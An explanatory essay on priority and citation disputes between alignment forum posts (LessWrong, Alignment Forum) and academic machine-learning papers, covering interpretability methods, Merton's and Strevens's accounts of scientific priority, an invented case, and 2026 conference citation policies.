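# Priority disputes between alignment forum posts and academic papers

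## Where alignment ideas are posted and how they reach papers

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. A good part of its literature first appeared on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, rather than in journals or conference proceedings. Priority disputes, which are disputes over who first made an idea public, arise because many ideas have appeared in both places. Sometimes an academic group publishes an idea without mentioning an earlier forum post, and sometimes a forum author presents as new a technique that academics published years before. Most of the disputed ideas concern what goes on inside language models. Judging either complaint requires knowing what a forum post is, who could have come across it, and how its text and date compare with those of a paper.

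### The two websites

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, founded LessWrong, the older site, in 2009, after he and others had spent three years writing on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's declared subject is human reasoning. According to its FAQ, AI became a common topic partly because Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and his essays drew readers who cared about both subjects.

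The Alignment Forum is narrower and meant for researchers. Its team announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October 2018, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It replaced the smaller Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. The LessWrong team runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on one codebase and one database. The software automatically copies every new Alignment Forum post and comment to LessWrong, as the team explains in the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

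Only selected LessWrong posts appear on the AI Alignment Forum. According to the Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Almost three years after its launch, the Forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments from several hundred researchers.

Under the rules in the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, a non-member's submission enters a queue, and the Forum accepts or rejects it within three days. Meanwhile the text is posted on LessWrong, where everyone can read and discuss it, and it stays there whatever the Forum decides. The LessWrong date is therefore the one to use when working out who was first. In reply to a complaint titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a Forum administrator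 said that the site seldom accepts membership applications and usually points applicants to LessWrong.

### What happens to a post

LessWrong's moderators look at every new post but do not referee it. They remove spam, sometimes turn away new writers, and decide whether a post belongs on the Frontpage or stays a "personal blogpost". The Frontpage is the default view, for posts of lasting interest that explain rather than persuade, while readers have to look for personal blogposts. The moderators also pick about three posts a week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

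Readers then vote on the post, and the sum of their votes is its karma. Votes from users with high karma count for more. The LessWrong team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, so a high score shows that regular users liked the post. It is weak evidence that the post is correct and hardly any evidence that it is original.

Comments appear publicly under a post, and commenters can point out earlier papers there, so the thread is a natural place to check what an author had heard about and when. The record is imperfect because authors with enough karma (50 for a personal post, 2,000 for one on the Frontpage) can delete comments under their own posts, and can remove a whole thread without a public notice. Authors can also edit a post after publishing it. LessWrong keeps past versions, but a reader who opens a post from 2020 sees the latest wording under the original date.

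Like a forum post, a preprint on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers deposit their papers, appears without peer review. But arXiv dates and keeps every version, scholarly search engines index it, and its moderators expect submissions to look like research articles. JanB, a LessWrong user who urged forum authors to deposit their work there, estimated that submitting a post that already looks like a paper can take less than an hour. He added that other posts need reformatting first, and that arXiv may still not accept them.

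Academic machine learning researchers usually publish their work as conference papers. They submit by a deadline, a few reviewers read the paper and accept or reject it, and the accepted version goes into the proceedings as a fixed text that others can cite. The process takes months. In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue that aims to combine the strengths of academic publishing and alignment forums, complained that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. They also criticized the forums, where a few posts get deep scrutiny and less popular ones often go without deep expert review.

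Laboratories also publish articles on their own websites, where they control the date and the contents. The best-known examples in interpretability are the Circuits thread, which Chris Olah and other OpenAI researchers published on the site Distill between March 2020 and April 2021, and the Transformer Circuits thread, which several of them began after moving to the AI company Anthropic. Researchers cite both much as they cite papers. OpenAI later opened a more informal outlet, its alignment blog. The first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper, which is very close to how people use the Alignment Forum.

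### Activations and features

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this through a series of layers, each of which receives a list of numbers for every token in the text, changes the list and passes it on. The network computes these numbers, called activations, anew for each input. Its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer changes the list, stay the same after training ends.

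The activations for a single token at a single layer are a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property that the arrow encodes, such as the text being in French. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, formally defines a feature as a direction in this space. If h is the activations and v is a direction of length one, the dot product v · h measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding 2v to the activations changes them to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength by exactly 2, to 4.6.

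A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain this by the model having more features to encode than neurons to encode them with. Researchers call the resulting arrangement, in which features share neurons as overlapping directions, superposition. It is still an assumption that all features are directions, but the methods below rely on it or on something similar.

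Most of the disputed techniques do something simple to h:

- Activation steering adds a direction to h in order to change what the model writes.
- Activation patching swaps part of h for the activations from a different input, to see what that part causes.
- The logit lens takes h from a middle layer and converts it into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

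All of these belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

### Why authors posted and did not submit

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability work circulated on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and researchers rarely put it on arXiv or submitted it to academic venues. This account comes from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the two communities that study the insides of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe give no count, so "most" is an informed judgement, and both come from the academic side of the split they describe. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the same account but draw on Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so they add little independent support.

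In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, the people who built the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly. Their claim about speed has held up better than their claim about thoroughness, if the founders of the Alignment Journal are right that feedback on forums is uneven.

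Authors also posted on the Forum for its audience. By 2021 its members included researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a post reached many of the people whose opinion its author cared about. Many authors also had no habit of publishing elsewhere. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe newcomers from outside natural language processing (NLP, the academic study of computers and language), or from outside machine learning altogether, who came because they believed language models might pose an existential risk.

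Some alignment work also fits badly into machine-learning conferences. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) first announced the Alignment Journal in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They intend it for work that deserves closer assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted at a conference, for example because it doesn't improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark.

Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability findings at all, because they worried that a better understanding of networks would help others build more capable and dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics. The worry better explains why people would keep findings private than why they would post them on LessWrong, where anyone can read them. At most, it was a reason to prefer a small readership to a large one.

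Academics and forum researchers lost track of each other's work. Academics in NLP had held a popular workshop on interpretability, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018, and many of them did not know that a second community was growing on the forums. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, forum researchers may have read their absence as a lack of interest. Once forum researchers started publishing, academics complained that these researchers did not know the earlier work on interpreting language models. Even a careful literature search could miss an earlier forum post. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found 23 publications for 2024, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They point out that such databases do not list blogs and forums.

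Chat messages and closed workshops are worse for this purpose, since outsiders have no dated public record of them to consult.

### Posts and papers in 2025 and 2026

Forum researchers began submitting work to the large machine-learning conferences in 2023, and in 2024 they helped run a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at one of them, ICML. Nobody seems to have counted how many posts now get a conference or journal version, but this appears to be common for interpretability work and still irregular for conceptual work.

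*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) shows how smoothly work can reach publication. Its author list includes people from independent safety organisations, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. It was released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, by September. Because the group was large and well connected, this one case doesn't show how the average post fares.

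The Alignment Journal's founders started it because they think the patchy path from forum posts to peer review needs fixing. In September 2026 the journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and its editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They require every submission to be available on arXiv or a similar server, so a forum post alone does not qualify. They also decline, without review, interpretability results that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. This rule would exclude a fair share of what people post about language models. Authors who want a peer-reviewed version of that work would realistically still need to post a preprint and then submit it to a machine-learning conference or workshop.

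### The cases by date

The works that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite give at least a rough order for five of the disputed ideas, and it does not favour one side. Publication years are enough to show that academics had steering vectors before the forums did, but not to order a post and a preprint from the same spring. Three further cases fall outside a history of interpretability methods: the argument now known as goal misgeneralization, the picture of language models as simulators, and the discovery of "glitch tokens" that make models misbehave.

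| Case | Forum post, guide or web article | Academic paper or preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2020: the original post | 2022: a paper with a closely related method |
| Activation patching | 2022: a popular guide to the field, which credits a paper of that year | 2020: the first two papers to apply it to neural networks |
| Steering vectors | 2023: work from alignment researchers | 2022: an academic paper |
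| Sparse autoencoders | 2023: Anthropic's web article | 2018: papers on sparse encodings in NLP; 2024: a conference paper on sparse autoencoders in language models |
| Refusal direction | 2024: work from alignment researchers | June 2024: their preprint |

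## What priority is and how it differs from credit and citation

A table of dates can show, at best, who published first. People who complain about a missing reference usually also want recognition from the field, a citation in a particular paper, or an admission that the later authors had read the earlier work. Five terms cover these complaints, and people often use them interchangeably.

- Priority means having been the first to make an idea or result public. A researcher who worked out a method in a private notebook in 2019 has no priority over someone who posted it in 2021, because nobody else could read the notebook.
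- Credit means the recognition a research community gives for a contribution. It can go to someone without priority. James Sakoda developed computational models of segregation in his dissertation, twenty years before the economist Thomas Schelling published one, and Sakoda's journal article came out one issue before Schelling's in the same journal. Introductory courses still teach the "Schelling model". Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use the case to show how far credit can drift from priority.
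- Citation means a reference in one text to another. Biologists distinguish proximate causes (how a trait works) from ultimate causes (why it evolved), and usually credit Ernst Mayr, who wrote about the distinction in the 1960s. In 2011 Kevin Laland and his co-authors cited a 1930s article in which J. Baker had already drawn it, and went on calling it "Mayr's distinction". Baker got the citation and Mayr kept the credit.
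- Acknowledgement means thanks for help, usually in a note at the start or end of a paper. A colleague who suggests an experiment over lunch may get an acknowledgement without having published anything that the authors could cite.
- Plagiarism means presenting someone else's ideas or words as one's own. It requires taking something. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof by John von Neumann, which seemed to rule out any deterministic theory underneath quantum mechanics. Almost nobody noticed. John Bell found the flaw independently in 1964, and physicists credited him. Hermann lost credit that she deserved, but Bell did not plagiarise her.

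Authors may cite an earlier work as the source of their method, as general background, or as an example of a mistake, and citation counts do not distinguish between these uses.

### Why scientists fight over being first

The standard account of priority disputes comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton's *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Merton set out to explain why otherwise reserved scientists fight bitterly when someone else claims their discovery, and why bystanders with nothing to gain often join in. Vanity might explain why the claimants fight, but not why bystanders join them.

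Merton, as Rubin and Schneider summarise him, holds that scientists regard a discovery as a kind of property. The discoverer is rewarded with recognition, such as a law or comet named after them, a Nobel Prize, membership of an academy, or a place in the histories. Scientists share a norm that this recognition belongs to whoever made the discovery first. A rival's claim therefore looks like attempted theft to the scientist it challenges, and like an injustice to bystanders.

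*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) lists harmful effects of the norm: secrecy in the early stages of research, violent conflicts, and a stream of premature publications meant to support later claims. People on the forums call the last of these flag-planting, which means publishing a thin early version of an idea to claim it.

Many scientists say they don't care about priority. The physicist Lord Kelvin remarked that questions of priority become insignificant next to the advance of knowledge. Merton answered such claims with a rule of thumb: when a biography says its subject had no interest in priority, the reader will probably find the subject in a priority fight not many pages later. The surgeon William Halsted's biographer called him indifferent to such matters, then some twenty pages on printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have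 anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Merton thought that scientists absorb two conflicting values, originality and humility, so they want recognition and are embarrassed to want it. He picked his examples by hand, so they do not show how often the rule holds.

### Multiple discovery

Priority disputes need at least two discoverers, and Merton thought it was normal in science for people to discover the same thing independently. He called such discoveries "multiples" and discoveries made by only one person "singletons". The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 multiples in 1922. Merton pointed out that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery for centuries.

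One argument is, roughly, that people who independently make the same discovery often have little in common except the state of knowledge and the problems that attract attention at the time. So once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and enough people are looking at a problem, somebody is very likely to solve it. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) extended this to discoveries that seem to have been made only once. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes Merton's view as being that singletons are multiples that somebody forestalled, meaning that other researchers were working toward the same discovery and stopped when they learned that they were too late. Scientists' anxiety about priority is part of the evidence, because it makes little sense unless they expect rivals to be close behind, as Alfred Russel Wallace was behind Charles Darwin.

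The main weakness is that the record consists of people who succeeded. Historians seldom know how many others worked on a problem and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely. Merton conceded this and wrote that "inevitability" holds only under conditions that nobody had identified well. The claim about singletons is weaker still, since one can nearly always imagine a rival who would eventually have made the same discovery.

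Critics also said that the theory leaves no room for genius. Merton answered that a genius is someone whose discoveries it would take a group of other scientists to rediscover. On this view, a genius speeds up science a great deal but is not irreplaceable.

The part of Merton's work that matters most for forum posts is his argument against treating every discoverer after the first as superfluous. That view assumes that a published discovery automatically becomes part of science. Often others overlook the discovery, and the field starts to use the idea only after someone finds it again, as happened with Hermann's criticism of von Neumann. A rediscovery may therefore do more for a field than the original did, although the original author keeps priority.

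### Why only the first gets the reward

Merton explained why scientists care about being first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asked why a community should want a rule that gives all the reward to the first discoverer and none to someone who worked just as hard but finished a week later. Under the priority rule as he defines it, scientists earn rewards for achievement, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement.

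He defends the rule for its effect on which projects researchers choose. A second discovery, he argues, usually brings society little extra benefit, so society needs researchers to cover several promising projects, with more people on the better ones. Researchers choose for themselves, weighing a project's chance of success against the credit they expect from it. A crowded project offers each of them a smaller chance of being first, so some will leave it for a less promising one.

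Suppose eight researchers compete for credit and can choose between two projects, each aimed at a different but equally valuable discovery. Project A succeeds with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.2, however many people work on them, and everyone on a project is equally likely to get there first. If all eight choose A, each has a 0.6 / 8 = 0.075 chance of the credit. Someone who moves to B alone has a 0.2 chance, so people will move until six work on A and two on B. Everyone then has a 0.1 chance, and nobody gains by switching. The expected number of discoveries has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. If a funder paid all eight by the hour instead, nobody would have a reason to try B.

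I think the argument is good for races that everyone is watching. It has three problems elsewhere.

Merton pointed out that a second discovery adds little only if the people who need the result have heard of the first.

Real rewards are also less lopsided than the rule implies. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017 in the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists deposit protein structures. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's research magazine, papers that came second received 21 percent fewer citations over five years and were almost 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all. Coming first still has advantages, so researchers have a reason to spread out, though a weaker one than in the example above. It's unclear how far these figures apply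 to alignment, because two teams that solve the same protein have plainly found the same thing, whereas people can argue for years about whether two alignment ideas are the same.

Rubin and Schneider raise the third problem. In Strevens's model the community as a whole hands the reward to the winner. In practice no one is in charge of this, and each scientist separately credits whoever he or she first heard of in connection with the discovery. (They reserve the word "credit" for these individual judgements and call the community's verdict "prestige".)

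They simulated this with a network of 100 scientists. Members join one at a time and form four links each, and they link to existing members with probability proportional to the number of links those members already have. Two members then make the same discovery at the same time. One after another, the others credit the discoverer they hear about from their nearest informed colleague. A discoverer wins if two thirds end up crediting them.

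In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, older members won priority contests more often because they had more links and news of their work travelled faster. The researchers then added a group that had only recently entered the field in large numbers. Members of the established group won 42.3 percent of their contests against the newer group, lost about 16.7 percent and tied the rest, although everyone was equally skilled. Lowering the winning threshold from two thirds to three fifths gave similar results.

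The obvious limitation of the simulation is that its scientists never check dates, but it also helps explain why people dispute priority. Someone who protests in public is trying to change what individual colleagues believe before most of them settle on the other name.

Alignment research is divided between academics and forum researchers, who seldom read each other's work. Rubin and Schneider did not simulate this kind of division. If members of each group credit whomever they heard of first, both groups can sincerely follow the priority rule and still credit different people.

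### Why discoveries carry the wrong names

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law and credited the idea to Merton, so the law is an example of itself. He explained that working scientists choose the names, usually long after the discovery, and few of them know the history.

In Rubin and Schneider's account, a name is shorthand, so a speaker picks the one that listeners will recognise. Newcomers use the common name so as not to look ignorant. Review articles repeat it for outsiders, and eventually it enters the history books. This would explain why Laland and his co-authors kept Mayr's name on a distinction they knew was older.

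The law is an exaggeration if taken literally, and whether a given name is wrong can depend on how one describes the discovery. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of Halley's comet, which many people had seen before Edmond Halley. His calculations allowed others to find its earlier appearances in historical records. The name is wrong if the discovery is the comet itself, but Halley has a good claim if the discovery is that many old sightings were of a single returning comet.

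### Four relations between an earlier and a later work

Suppose that a later paper resembles an earlier post. There are four possibilities, and different evidence supports each.

| Relation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Taken and credited | The later authors got the idea from the earlier work and said so | A citation for that idea in particular |
| Taken and uncredited | They got it from there and did not say so | A comment, email or talk that places the earlier work in their hands before they began; copied wording, notation or mistakes |
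| Rediscovered | They reached the same idea without taking it | Drafts, code or letters from before they could have seen the earlier work |
| Merely similar | The ideas differ but share a vocabulary or a step | A case in which one idea works and the other fails |

Publication dates can show that an earlier work did not take ideas from a later one, but only if no draft or talk of the later work was in circulation. They cannot prove that anyone took anything. Sakoda's article appeared one issue before Schelling's, which is too close for Schelling to have learned much from it in print. Sakoda's dissertation was twenty years old by then, so the dates leave open the possibility that Schelling knew of it. The historical research that Rubin and Schneider cite concluded that neither man had done anything wrong.

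Shared authors are stronger evidence, because someone who wrote both works knew about the first. An acknowledgement can also be very informative. If the later authors thank the earlier author for a conversation, they were at least in contact. Private correspondence would usually be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see it, and comments under a forum post are often the nearest public substitute.

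A missing citation on its own is weak evidence of borrowing, since an honest rediscovery would also lack one. Someone may also read an idea, forget the source and later believe the idea is their own. I would count that idea as taken, though not dishonestly. Codes of research conduct set their own standards for when a failure to cite becomes plagiarism.

### Five questions and an invented case

The same five questions apply to every case:

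1. Who stated the idea first?
2. Who demonstrated it?
3. What did the later authors know?
4. What did they cite, and for what?
5. Whom do later writers credit?

Demonstrating an idea means showing, by experiment or proof, that it holds on a case that matters. A sketch is a public statement of an idea with no evidence or only toy evidence. Scientists argued over sketches and proofs long before machine learning.

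Here is an invented case. In 2018 Brandt publishes a workshop paper on translation software. She shows that when a network's activations differ a lot between a sentence and its paraphrase, the translation is often wrong. In March 2023 Hale, who has not heard of Brandt, proposes on LessWrong that the same comparison, made between a question and a reworded version, could show when a language model is guessing. He tries it on three questions. A week later a commenter points him to Brandt's paper. In April Moreau, a doctoral student, comments that she and her supervisor Sato have been running something similar, and links to public code dated February. In October Moreau and Sato release a preprint with tests on six models and 20,000 questions. They cite Brandt in a list of papers on robustness and do not mention Hale. By 2025 survey authors call the method the Moreau–Sato test.

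Brandt stated the general idea first. Hale was the first to publish it for language models, and people could reasonably dispute whether that is a separate idea or an obvious application. Moreau and Sato's February code doesn't give them priority over Hale unless it was public in February and clear enough for a reader to recognise the idea. A date inside a code archive shows when somebody did the work, which may be before anyone else could see it.

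There is little dispute about who demonstrated the idea. Brandt did so for translation, and Moreau and Sato did so for language models. Hale's post is a sketch because it leaves three questions open.

The third question affects the assessment most. The February code is good evidence that Moreau and Sato rediscovered the idea rather than taking it from Hale, so omitting him was not plagiarism. But Moreau's comment shows that she knew about his post six months before the preprint came out, so the omission wasn't due to ignorance either. She could have fixed it with one sentence saying that Hale had proposed the method independently.

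The preprint cites Brandt, but for the wrong thing. It mentions her work on robustness but not that she had used the same test five years earlier. Someone who only checked the references for her name would miss this omission.

Later writers credit Moreau and Sato, and they are right to do so for the evidence on language models. The name also implies that the idea was theirs, which neither Hale nor Brandt would accept. Some people on LessWrong still link to Hale's post as the origin. They also overlook Brandt, although the comment that mentions her is directly below the post.

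## Whether a forum post counts as publication

In this hypothetical case, Hale's post had been on the open web for seven months when Moreau and Sato released their preprint. If a LessWrong post counts as publication, Hale was the first to publish the method for language models. Otherwise he has no priority, and leaving him out was at worst impolite.

Academics who call a text unpublished usually mean that no journal or conference has accepted it. For priority, the word has to mean something closer to "made public". In that sense a text publishes an idea if it meets four conditions:

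- Public: anyone can read it without the author's permission or membership of a group.
- Dated: someone other than the author can establish when it appeared.
- Stable: later readers can find out what it contained on that date.
- Complete enough to use: a competent reader could apply, test or check the idea without asking the author for a missing part.

A fixed, dated text lets readers work out years later who wrote what and when. Completeness matters because researchers give credit for work they can use. Peer review isn't required for priority, because reviewers judge whether a claim is sound and interesting, and a person can be first with an idea that nobody has checked.

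### How forum posts fare

A LessWrong post is public, but some public material is hard to find. In April 2024 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Dan H on LessWrong), objected to a post about removing a language model's tendency to refuse requests. He argued that his group had already shown this, citing as part of his evidence a demonstration in the code repository for the group's paper. The post's authors replied that they hadn't known about the demonstration. The paper didn't report that result, so they hadn't thought to look through the code. The file was public because anyone could have opened it. Its obscurity is a good excuse for not citing it, but not a reason to deny Hendrycks's group priority for whatever the file shows.

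The date of a forum post is rarely hard to establish. For an article on a laboratory's own website, readers have to trust the date the laboratory gives unless an independent archive saved a copy.

Forum texts do worst on stability. The 2024 dispute began with a comment from the Dan H account that relayed an argument by his co-author Andy Zou. The comment first claimed that the earlier paper "shows exactly this", and the post's authors replied to that charge of duplication. Then a new final sentence, "This should be cited", appeared in the comment without any note. Later readers saw a modest request for a citation followed by a strangely defensive reply, so the authors had to add a dated explanation. They also changed their own post, but they listed the changes in the thread, which gives readers roughly what arXiv's numbered versions would.

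Completeness is the hardest condition to judge. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, with its letters in alphabetical order, and he printed the solution two years later. The anagram was public, dated and stable, and it would have helped him prove that he already had the law. But nobody else could learn the law from it, so by these conditions he published the law in 1678.

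A sketch of a method can be complete enough to count as publication. Hale tried his comparison on only three questions, but anyone who read the post could have run it on others. How much priority a sketch brings depends on what it contains. One commenter who disagreed with Dan H in 2024 believed that their own Alignment Forum post was the earliest work on steering a model's refusals in this way, but added that this early version damaged the model's writing too much to be useful. Such a post can have priority for the attempt, but not for a working method.

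### Dating an idea by its arXiv paper

Hendrycks proposed a stricter standard in 2023, in the comments under a LessWrong post that introduced a way of steering language models through their activations. He thought the post's comparison with an academic preprint from December 2022, which edits a model's weights instead, was too brief. Someone replied that the academics weren't first either, because users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weights since October. Hendrycks answered that research takes months to write up, so it wasn't obvious who had been first in every sense. He wrote that the usual standard is the date a standard-sized paper first appears on arXiv, and by that standard the academics were first.

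He also argued that without this standard there would be an arms race, in which everyone posts snippets before doing careful and extensive work. This flag-planting argument is a serious one. Suppose a researcher posts ten one-paragraph guesses in January about how to make language models more honest, and in November a laboratory shows, after months of experiments, that one of them works. If any public statement established priority, the researcher would get part of the credit for an afternoon's work. Nobody would count the nine wrong guesses, and the laboratory's staff would have a reason to post guesses of their own next time.

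The arXiv-date rule probably describes what machine learning researchers do. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, assume this practice when they let authors post preprints, partly so that authors can have "the date-stamp of a public preprint".

The rule is less convincing as a standard for settling disputes. arXiv is a convenient place to look, but a forum post can be dated and stable too. The requirement of a standard-sized paper is what discourages flag-planting, and size is a poor measure of completeness. James Watson and Francis Crick announced the structure of DNA in 1953 in a paper of little more than a page. Someone who put a whole method into a short post would get no credit under the rule, and would do better to keep quiet until a full paper was ready, which is the secrecy Merton complained of.

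Posting on arXiv instead of a forum does not end the race for priority. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences in NLP, used to forbid authors to post preprints under their own names from a month before a submission deadline until the decision. It also barred them from updating preprints that were already online, because they could otherwise have posted a placeholder more than a month ahead and swapped in the real paper later, which the ACL called "flag planting". The ban ended in early 2024, and ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, announced that authors could post and discuss preprints at any time. In 2026, ICML complained of a related habit, "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme.

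A better defence is to give each text priority only for what it states in usable form. The researcher with ten guesses then has priority for a guess, which is worth very little, and Hale has priority for a procedure that others could run. The drawback is that somebody has to read and judge both texts, while checking an arXiv date takes seconds. A busy reviewer can reasonably start with the date, but in a dispute that people care about, relying on the date alone will often lead to the wrong answer.

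### Posts as drafts

The forum's defenders mostly answered Hendrycks by saying that posts are a different kind of thing from papers. His first complaint in 2023 was that the post's related-work section was too thin. He had partly misread it, because a formatting break made him think it cited two works instead of fourteen. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, thought the section was adequate and said the comments were a good place for readers to link missing work. Another commenter called it silly to hold forum posts to the standard of a journal.

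The most developed reply was that posting on LessWrong resembles submitting to a journal more than publishing in one. On this view, a comment pointing out a missing reference is a referee's report, and the author then revises. This is more or less what happened in that thread. The post's author fixed the formatting, moved references out of the footnotes and added a paragraph on the paper Hendrycks had asked about.

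The comparison doesn't weaken a post's claim to priority. Many journals print the dates on which they received and accepted a manuscript, and an author would naturally point to the earlier one. The comparison is weaker as a defence of missing references, because nobody on a forum decides that a revision is good enough, and the reviewers are whoever happens to turn up. A critic who sided with Hendrycks wrote that most people with the expertise to raise such points had given up or decided it wasn't worth their time. The commenter who made the comparison conceded that LessWrong has no good way of marking finished work, although posts selected for "Best of LessWrong" after a further review come closer.

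In the 2024 thread, a commenter agreed that the earlier paper belonged in the related-work section of a paper, but thought that people should be free to post research updates without a thorough literature review. Dan H accepted this on the condition that people who post such updates don't expect anyone to cite them. In his view, the refusal post's "Citing this work" section presented it as an academic product, even though the post left out the most relevant earlier paper. He again gave flag-planting as his reason. If posts earned citations without reviewing earlier work, he argued, it would make sense to publish one's research notes every day.

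The authors removed the "Citing this work" section to make clear that the post was an informal write-up, and added a section on related work. Under the reciprocity rule, either change would have been enough. An edit to one of the Dan H account's comments made the same distinction. If LessWrong is a place for rough drafts, leaving out related work was a minor issue, but it would be a bigger one if people meant to cite the post as they would a paper.

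The rule is a fair bargain between authors. People who want the recognition that comes with a paper should also do the work it requires. Surveying earlier research is among the most useful parts because it shows readers which part of a post is new. Forum authors can still skip this work if they are willing to forgo the recognition.

A forum post's failure to cite earlier work is a poor reason to leave the post uncited. Citations also help readers find out where an idea came from, and readers aren't to blame for what the post left out. If Moreau and Sato had taken their method from Hale, his failure to mention Brandt would not have made the method theirs. A post keeps whatever priority it has even if nobody owes it a citation, since its author's omissions don't change when it was posted.

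### What conferences require

The big conferences differ noticeably on whether reviewers may penalize a submission because its authors ignored some earlier work.

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally does not let reviewers reject a submission because of a comparison with a paper that appeared online after 1 March 2026, although it still expects authors to cite and discuss such papers as far as feasible. The exemption does not cover borrowing, because any paper that "influenced the submission is considered prior work". NeurIPS treats arXiv papers and refereed papers alike. It leaves harder questions, including "how to determine the date of publication", to the area chair, the researcher who oversees a paper's reviewers.

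ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* does not require authors to discuss works "made public less than two months before" the deadline, unless the two works share an author. Authors must cite publications that significantly influenced their work. ICML also reminds reviewers that citing all related work is often unnecessary, and asks them to consider whether a missing reference would change the paper's conclusions.

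ICLR defines publication most narrowly. Under its guide for 2026 reviewers, a paper is published when it appears at a peer-reviewed venue, which excludes arXiv. Authors don't have to compare their work with a paper that exists only on arXiv, however old it is, and may be excused for not knowing about it. They are "strongly encouraged to cite such related work if they are aware of it", but reviewers cannot reject a submission for lacking the comparison.

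The ACL says that authors should in principle cite and compare with all relevant earlier work, "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community". But refereed publications take priority over preprints, authors may be excused for missing a recent or little-cited preprint, and they need not make detailed comparisons with papers less than three months old. If they know of sound and relevant research, they should cite it "even if it has not been peer-reviewed". Under the ACL's *Reviewer Guidelines*, a reviewer who knows of uncited public research should mention it to the authors, but should generally not penalise them if it exists only as a preprint.

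| Organisation | Work too recent to count fully against a submission | Papers that are only on arXiv | Wording that might cover a forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Same as refereed papers | "papers that appeared online" |
| ICML, 2026 | Public for less than two months | No separate rule | "works that have been made public" |
| ICLR, 2026 | At a refereed venue for less than two months | Comparison optional, citation encouraged | "non peer-reviewed" papers |
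| ACL | Less than three months old (detailed comparison only) | Cite if known, ignorance often excusable | Work presented in any way |

None of the four says whether authors should cite a blog or forum post. NeurIPS mentions personal websites and social media, but only as places where authors may post their own preprints without breaking anonymity. The ACL once defined a preprint as any non-refereed paper posted online, which might well have included a long LessWrong post, but that definition was part of the lapsed ban on preprints, not a rule about whom to cite.

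Suppose Hale had posted on 10 January 2026, and Moreau had seen the post before submitting her own work. At ICML, whose deadline was 28 January, the post would be eighteen days old and she could ignore it. At NeurIPS it would fall well before the cut-off, so she would have to address it if the area chair accepted that a post is a paper. At ICLR, whose next deadline was 16 September, the post would be eight months old but not peer-reviewed. If the 2026 guidance still applied, ICLR would encourage her to cite it but would not penalize her for leaving it out. At an ACL conference she should cite it if it looked sound, because she knew of it. If she had taken the method from Hale, she would owe him a citation at all of these venues. ICML, for example, requires authors to cite the work they use and makes no exception for work that appeared on a website.

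Hendrycks was only partly right in 2023 to say that conferences, unlike most researchers, ignore papers that are only on arXiv. By 2026, ICLR took that position, but NeurIPS clearly did not.

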